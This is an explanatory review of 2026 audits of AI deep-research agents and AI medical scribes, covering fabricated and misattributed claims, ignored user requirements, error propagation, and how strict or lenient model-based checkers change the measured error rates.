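A citation check on the finished report can't show whether the agent misread a page, cited the wrong one or invented the claim. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined the whole research process of five commercial agents and one open-source agent. They reconstructed each agent's plans, searches and summaries from what its web interface displayed, then split the summaries into claims. They compared each claim in the final report with the pages it cited. If those pages didn't support the claim, the researchers searched everything else the agent had retrieved. They classed the claim as misattributed if they found support there and as fabricated if they didn't.

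| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | User's requirements ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible |
| Salesforce (open source) | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% |

The first two columns add up to between 22% and 23% for each of the first four agents, so a single support score would rate them about equal. But a misattributed claim needs a new citation, while a fabricated one needs another search or deletion. A claim labelled "fabricated", like one labelled "not supported", isn't necessarily false.

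The last column shows a failure that claim checking misses. A user might ask for full-time jobs and get a well-sourced list that includes part-time ones. Claim checking also can't tell whether the agent should have answered at all. Zhan and colleagues altered 25 questions so that no answer existed. Gemini answered all of them. The Salesforce agent declined 80% and Qwen 72%, but neither got any of the 25 answerable questions right.

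Errors also spread from one step to the next. For Gemini and OpenAI, over 57% of the errors that caused later ones occurred in the first third of the research. All the agents tended to favour pages they had found early, even when later pages were more relevant. Checking only the final report would not correct later searches that were based on an early mistake.

These rates are not estimates of ordinary performance, because the other 75 questions were the ones on which two other agents had made the most errors. The checker reached 95.2% accuracy on FEVER, but the researchers refined it three times against labels from 20 research runs, so its good final result on those runs isn't an independent test.

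*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined where errors arise in three systems in which several agents share the work. Agents that summarised a single document made the fewest mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the summaries of all the documents found for a query had a mistake rate of 62.0%. The difficulty of combining sources may not be the only cause, because weaker models wrote the early summaries in some of these systems.

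*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compared the errors agents made during 2,790 research runs with their final answers. Gaps in the evidence were the most common error, but runs with them failed less often than runs with rarer errors, such as a missed check or a misread requirement. Counting all errors equally, as factual precision does, would therefore give the most weight to a less harmful kind of error.

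### An audit of medical notes

A web search may miss evidence, but a recorded conversation contains everything that a summary of it should reflect. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used this advantage to audit three commercial AI scribes, products that turn a medical consultation into a note for the clinician to sign. The researchers put 142 consultations through the products, which wrote 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. Some were recordings of UK doctors with actors, some came from a US research collection, and the researchers wrote the rest.

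The checking had two stages:

1. A model read each note 12 times, looking for a specific kind of error in 11 passes and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
2. Two models from different developers compared each of these with the full transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements.

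The panel confirmed 618 errors, in 31.3% of the notes. Excluding duplicates, the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. In one note, the maximum dose of paracetamol was half what the doctor had prescribed. Two products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Another note named a patient "Gemzar", which is a chemotherapy drug. The products might not have invented names and dates if they had had access to patient records. Excluding those errors, 24.8% of the notes had a confirmed error.

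The share of suspected errors that the panel confirmed varied widely by type:

| Suspected error | Number | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

Reviewers can check a dose directly against the transcript, but the last three types also require a judgement about what belongs in a note or how firmly it should state something. The panel confirmed them at a fifth to a seventh of the rate for doses. Fox and colleagues had a model review 40 of the rejected omissions. About two thirds were rejected because the fact was not important or not needed in that kind of note, and a quarter because it appeared elsewhere in the note. Finding an omission therefore requires a judgement about what matters,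 even when the source is complete.

The instructions to the panel had an even larger effect. Fox and colleagues had one of the same models judge 1,295 of the suspected errors again, with the same evidence but a more lenient instruction to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

| Reviewer | Errors confirmed | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|
| First model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
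| Second model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes could support the claim that one in four has an error or that nearly all do. Clinicians did not settle which is right. Two of them, working separately, judged 32 of the 33 panel-confirmed errors they saw to be genuine, but also all 13 of the panel-rejected ones. This suggests that the panel was too strict, or that clinicians tend to agree with any suggested error they are shown.

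Differences in the standard may also explain why earlier human audits disagree. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in those audits, compared with 23.1% in this one. But the share of notes with an omission was similar in another study (18%) and this audit (15.4%).

### Real use and known truth

Each audit lacks something that a controlled experiment would have, and none combines a released product, real users' requests and known answers.

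| Audit | What it tested | Where the requests came from | What it checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Its own models, with search | Prompts representative of ChatGPT use | Web pages the grader found |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | Commercial and open models in a research agent | Research benchmarks | Pages the report cited |
| Zhan and colleagues | Five commercial products and one open system | Deliberately difficult questions | Pages the agent retrieved |
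| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial products | Recorded and written consultations | Full transcripts |

An audit can compare products, but it usually can't explain why they differ. Perplexity and OpenAI's agent differ in their models, search engines, instructions and much else, and a company may change any of these without notice. Fox and colleagues had no version numbers for the scribes, only the dates they collected the notes. They gave all three products the same consultations, a useful control, but one product received text and the other two received audio. They therefore decline to rank the products.

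Realistic material can still expose problems that a designed test misses. Fox and colleagues planted documentation traps, such as details that scribes tend to mishandle, in 30 of the consultations they wrote. Only 18.3% of the notes from those 30 consultations had a confirmed error, compared with 43.4% of the notes from the recorded UK consultations. The recordings probably contained difficulties that the researchers hadn't thought to write in, such as names that nobody could hear clearly.
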